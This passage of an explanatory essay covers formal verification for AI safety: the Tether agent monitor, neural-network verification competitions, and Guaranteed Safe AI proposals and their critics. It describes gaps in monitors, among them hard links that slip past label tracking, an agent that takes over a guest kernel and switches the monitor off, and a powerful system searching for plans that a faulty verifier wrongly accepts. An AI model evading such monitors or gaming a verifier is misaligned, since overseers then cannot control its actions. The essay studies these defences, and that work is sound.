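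Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 involved undeclared hosts. An operator might want to know about those anyway. Tracking directly caused the other 17 blocks. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file, including the secret ones, and Tether has to treat the agent as having seen them.

A false-alarm rate of 4.7% can still be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks and Tether blocks all 10, it also blocks about 470 harmless runs, so about 98% of its blocks are false alarms.

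Labels also accumulate. None of Tether's actions lowers T, so an agent that reads the inventory to count the servers can't afterwards upload a report, even one that says only "all checks passed". The usual remedy is declassification, where a person or a trusted program decides that some data may go out despite its label. Tether's developers left it out because their policy didn't need it, though they say it would be easy to add. Any person or program that declassifies data becomes part of the trusted base, and Tallam and Miller warn that people who see too many security prompts approve them without reading them.

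Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL, an earlier system that labels the individual values an agent handles, completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under a strict policy. They attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. However, they give no figure for the same agent without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many of the failures the labels caused.

Following individual values reduces false alarms but can miss leaks. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program sends the same harmless message n times, where n is a secret number. No message contains the secret, but anyone who can read the server's log can learn n by counting the messages. Tether would treat every message as carrying the secret if the program had read n from a file, but this approach also makes it block harmless programs. Even so, Tether can't precisely guarantee noninterference,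 because that requires comparing two runs and a monitor observes only one.

### Inferring what an action means

All of the Lean proofs about Tether start from a description of an action, such as "copy the inventory to the report". But the agent issues shell commands, and one command can start a script that does almost anything, so a component called Isolate has to work out what happened. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the Linux kernel, and holds back network traffic until the rules allow it. If the program read one file and then wrote another, Isolate reports a copy, even if the read and the write were unrelated. If the rules forbid an action, Tether discards the changes.

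No proof covers Isolate. If it misses a copy, the engine applies the rules correctly to a wrong account of events, and the inventory leaks. To find such mistakes, the developers generated chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew, carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and checked whether Tether reached the same decision. They also had an AI agent attack the system. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the developers fixed what it found. One gap was hard links, which give one file two names. A tracker that doesn't know about them may label one name and not the other. The 0% result comes from only ten tasks in a simple artificial environment, so it is weak evidence about a determined attacker.

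Tether's trusted base also includes the Linux kernel, the tracing tool, the layered file system, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime. Its guarantee excludes attacks on the kernel. Combining Tether with a verified kernel to fill that gap isn't straightforward. If the agent runs in a Linux virtual machine on seL4, its programs send their requests to the Linux kernel inside that machine. A monitor inside the virtual machine can see those requests, but an agent that takes over that Linux kernel can switch the monitor off. A monitor outside it is safe from the agent but sees only network packets and disk blocks, from which it is much harder to work out what a command did.

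Another approach is to give the agent a fixed set of tools instead of a shell. AWS's AgentCore checks every request from an agent to a tool against Cedar rules. Each request names the action, such as sending a certain file to a certain address, so the checker has less to infer. But the tool then has to match its description, so its code becomes part of the trusted base. Developers could plausibly verify a few narrow tools, but if a tool runs any script the agent writes, the checker would again have to infer what the script will do, as it would with a shell.

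## Verifying the AI model itself and its effects in the world

Kernels and policy checkers restrict what an agent's AI model can affect, without examining the model itself. Some researchers try to prove properties of the model, and others want proofs about what an AI system does to the world outside the computer. Existing proofs about neural networks mostly cover fairly small networks and narrow properties. Proofs about the outside world also need a mathematical model of that world, which is much harder to get right than a model of a processor.

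### What people prove about neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the products. Many networks then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which make up most of the network's parameters.

Local robustness is the property researchers study most. Suppose a network correctly classifies a photo as a stop sign. It is robust around this photo if it still outputs "stop sign" whenever each pixel value changes by at most a small amount. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark with images of 3,072 numbers, each of which may rise or fall by up to one brightness step out of 255. Counting only whole steps, this allows up to about 10^1,465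 different images, and a proof of robustness covers all of them.

The competition also includes properties of control systems. One benchmark has 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers about the aircraft. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 questions in the benchmark, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

### How a verifier bounds the output

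Most of the best tools use bound propagation, which computes a range that is certain to contain the network's output for all the permitted inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the main versions. A tiny network shows how they differ. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and it computes:

**h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂**

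We want to prove that y is never more than 1. This is true, because y is just x without its sign.

1. The simplest method tracks a range for each unit separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is correct but too imprecise to prove the property, because the method ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be large.

2. A better method, CROWN, bounds each unit by a straight line. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Here this means that h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When we add these, x cancels, so y ≤ 1 and the proof is complete.

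3. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem. When x is at least 0, h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. When x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. After the split, even the simplest method proves the property.

For the stop sign, the verifier would bound the difference between the network's score for "stop sign" and its score for each other class. If all these differences stay positive, the network's answer can't change.

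Splitting eventually gives an exact answer for any ReLU network, but k undecided units can require up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. The tool α,β-CROWN, which has won every competition since 2021, checks thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor and tries to rule out most of the others with tight bounds.

### Why the exact problem is hard

As Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, the 2017 paper on the Reluplex verifier proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists.

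The proof shows that networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a, b and c must each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and we want "a or b or not c" to hold. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 otherwise, and a network can add up such units for thousands of conditions. For an input x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, and the network can add up this expression over all its inputs. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes both sums 0. A verifier that could quickly answer every question about ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which nobody knows how to do.

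This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The 2025 competition included 100 puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved them all.

### Networks in the competition and language models

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. In some of these questions, only a single pixel could change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the benchmark was still in use a year later.

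Developers of leading language models mostly don't publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,200 times as many as VGG-16.

Even this comparison is too favourable, because language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than VGG-16. Transformers multiply computed values by each other, whereas VGG-16 mostly multiplies them by fixed weights. The 2025 benchmark for image transformers used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and its designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The best tool proved 125 of 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. It would have done better on a random selection, because the designers had removed the easiest properties. Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large as these networks.

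The number of parameters isn't a perfect measure of how hard a network is to verify either. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for an artificial network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. Their method spreads the work over several graphics processors, which helps with memory but doesn't remove the exponential number of cases.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about attention heads in language models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which words influence each other. In one test, ordinary robustness bounds couldn't distinguish two heads, but bounds for a set of paraphrased sentences could. Such results may help researchers understand a model, but they are far from a proof about everything it might write.

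Verifiers can also be wrong. In one benchmark from 2025, all 50 properties were false, yet two tools reported 12 and 18 of them as proved. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues point out, so a proof may not quite apply to the network as it runs. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

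### Why nobody can specify a harmless answer

Even if a verifier could handle a trillion parameters, someone would still have to specify what it should prove. For the stop sign, a person supplies the correct label, and the property to prove is that the label stays the same. There is no comparable label for a harmless answer. An explanation of which cleaning products produce poisonous gas when mixed protects most readers but could help a poisoner. Whether it causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, neither of which is in the text.

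Researchers can replace harmlessness with a property they can state formally, but that property may miss much of what they care about. The competition's safeNLP benchmark, for instance, uses small networks that classify sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot. An unverified language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generate paraphrases of a sentence and draw the smallest box that contains all their lists of numbers. The verifier must prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label.

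α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, proving 433 properties and finding counterexamples to 647. But a counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may lie outside the box. Even a successful proof therefore doesn't show that the classifier recognises every dangerous way of asking the question.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that the way forward is to specify an AI system's effects on the world instead of its text. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

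- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The specification can allow for some risk. For example, it could require that a plan raise the probability of a blackout by no more than ε, compared with doing nothing:

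**P(blackout if the system acts) ≤ P(blackout if it does nothing) + ε**

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society already requires high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. They conclude that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. They think their approach could provide such evidence while remaining competitive with AI systems that lack guarantees.

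Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*, calling proof "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). Their strongest argument is that no level of intelligence can make a false theorem true. People could therefore have an untrusted AI system write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, and run the program only if a simple checker accepts the proof.

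In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting code from a large network and verifying the code instead of the network. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, but if the method worked for complex skills, people could run the verified code and discard the network. He also proposes making AGI illegal unless its developers can provide quantitative safety bounds, much as the law requires for medicines.

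Omohundro emphasises that safety has to cover several levels at once. Even if self-driving cars had perfect software, someone could hire many of them to block roads and extort money. He thinks manufacturers will have to model the relevant behaviour at every level, from chips to society, and supply certificates that a machine can check.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

The best-funded attempt to build such a system is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gave the programme's budget as £59 million and described plans for a common language for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate useful AI with mathematical guarantees, to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

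In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop the required machine-learning capabilities. ARIA (2025) said it now expected many of them to appear soon anyway, and would probably not have selected any team.

The programme's new director, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. The programme has moved the £18 million for machine learning to tools that fleets of AI agents can use to produce verified software and other formal models. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Its first application is cybersecurity, and she cites seL4 and the HACMS helicopter as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade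 software and hardware are secure. The projects include work on containing AI agents.

The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, still aims to verify control systems for energy grids and medical devices. But its first targets are now much more like a verified kernel than a model of the world. This seems sensible, because software has a precise meaning and AI has already made proofs about it much easier to produce. The change also postpones the hardest part of the original proposal, and the programme probably won't settle whether that part is feasible.

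### The world has no exact model

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification derives guarantees from completely specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection to proposals that need proofs about biology, and says such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

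Dickson also argues that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the initial conditions. Suppose that any error in our measurement of a system doubles every day. To predict the system's state 30 days ahead to within one unit, we would have to measure its present state to within about a billionth of a unit, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. A proof about how a new chemical affects people might need comparable detail about their bodies.

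A proof also holds only for the model of a system, which may differ from the system itself. Spectre exploited processor behaviour that formal models had left out, even though the designers knew how they had built the processors. AI adds a further danger, because a powerful system may search through many plans for one that the verifier accepts. Suppose the world model wrongly classifies one in a million harmful plans as safe. A person who proposed a few harmful plans would almost certainly not find the error, but a system that tried ten million would find about ten that pass. The system wouldn't need bad intentions, because the plans that look best in a faulty model may do so because of its faults.

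### Probabilities, narrow domains and checked outputs

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro accepts most of the specific points but draws different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Supporters of guaranteed safety have three main ways to reduce the need for an exact model of the world.

They can prove a bound on probability instead of a certainty. Ammann's plan allows for several kinds of uncertainty, including cases where people can't assign exact probabilities. This makes the model more honest, but the model can still be wrong. If the proof bounds the risk at ε when the model is adequate, and q is the probability that it isn't, then:

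**P(harm) ≤ ε + q**

If ε is one in a billion and q is 1%, the bound is still about 1%. A stronger proof would barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from q, which people have to estimate from evidence about the world.

Statistical tests can work without a world model. If a system passes 3,000 independent random tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of such cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is an example of research on such bounds for language models. But like Cedar's random tests, these bounds provide little assurance against an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately.

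Results from the 2025 competition are a reason for caution about weaker guarantees. NNV, a tool that can use a statistical method on larger networks, reported proving 190 of 200 properties in one image benchmark. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200 properties, so at least 19 of NNV's claims were wrong.

Narrow domains reduce q because people understand them better. One competition benchmark contains small control systems with two to six state variables. As in the kernel proofs, one shows that such a system is safe by finding an invariant, here a set S of safe states that the controller never leaves. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of the benchmark's questions. The result still depends on the equations for how the system moves, but engineers can measure a motor or a valve much more accurately than they can predict a conversation.

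It is also often easier to check each output than to verify the model that produced it. In the xv6 project, Rocq checked the proofs Claude wrote, and nobody proved anything about Claude itself. Finding a good plan for a power grid is hard, but a program can fairly easily check that a plan keeps every power line within its limit. For a system that has to act continuously, Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. If the monitor blocks any action that would take the system out of S, and the backup can always keep the system in S, the main controller can be an unverified neural network.

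This is probably the most useful reply, because it works for models of any size. Verified rules for agents' actions rely on the same idea. But it requires outputs that a program can check, such as code, schedules or commands to a machine. It doesn't help with advice to a patient or an email to a colleague, where the harm depends on how a person responds. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this can't replace work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted to such tasks would lose out to more general ones.

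### Undecidable, intractable and unspecifiable

When people say that verifying AI is impossible, they may mean quite different things.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. One example is whether an arbitrary program will ever delete a certain file. The robustness of a given ReLU network around a given image is decidable, however, since a verifier can in principle try every case. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of a property only if the property holds in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. A system could therefore be safe in reality and have no proof of its safety, although supporters of provable safety sometimes cite the theorem to argue that every safe system must have one. This matters little in practice, because developers can choose a design that they can prove safe.

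A problem is intractable if solving it takes too much time or labour. Exactly verifying a very large neural network and proving all of Linux correct are both intractable with current methods. Better algorithms, AI-written proofs and simpler designs can all help. Faster computers help little if a verifier has to try all 2ᵏ cases for k undecided units, because a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more units.

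Nobody knows how to write "this answer will harm nobody" as a formal specification, and neither faster computers nor easier proofs would change that. This limit may not be permanent, since confidentiality was also an informal idea until researchers defined noninterference. But noninterference compares two runs of a machine whose states people can describe exactly, while a definition of harm would have to describe people, what they want and what happens to them. So far, the researchers who propose guaranteed safe AI have a framework for such a definition but not the definition itself.
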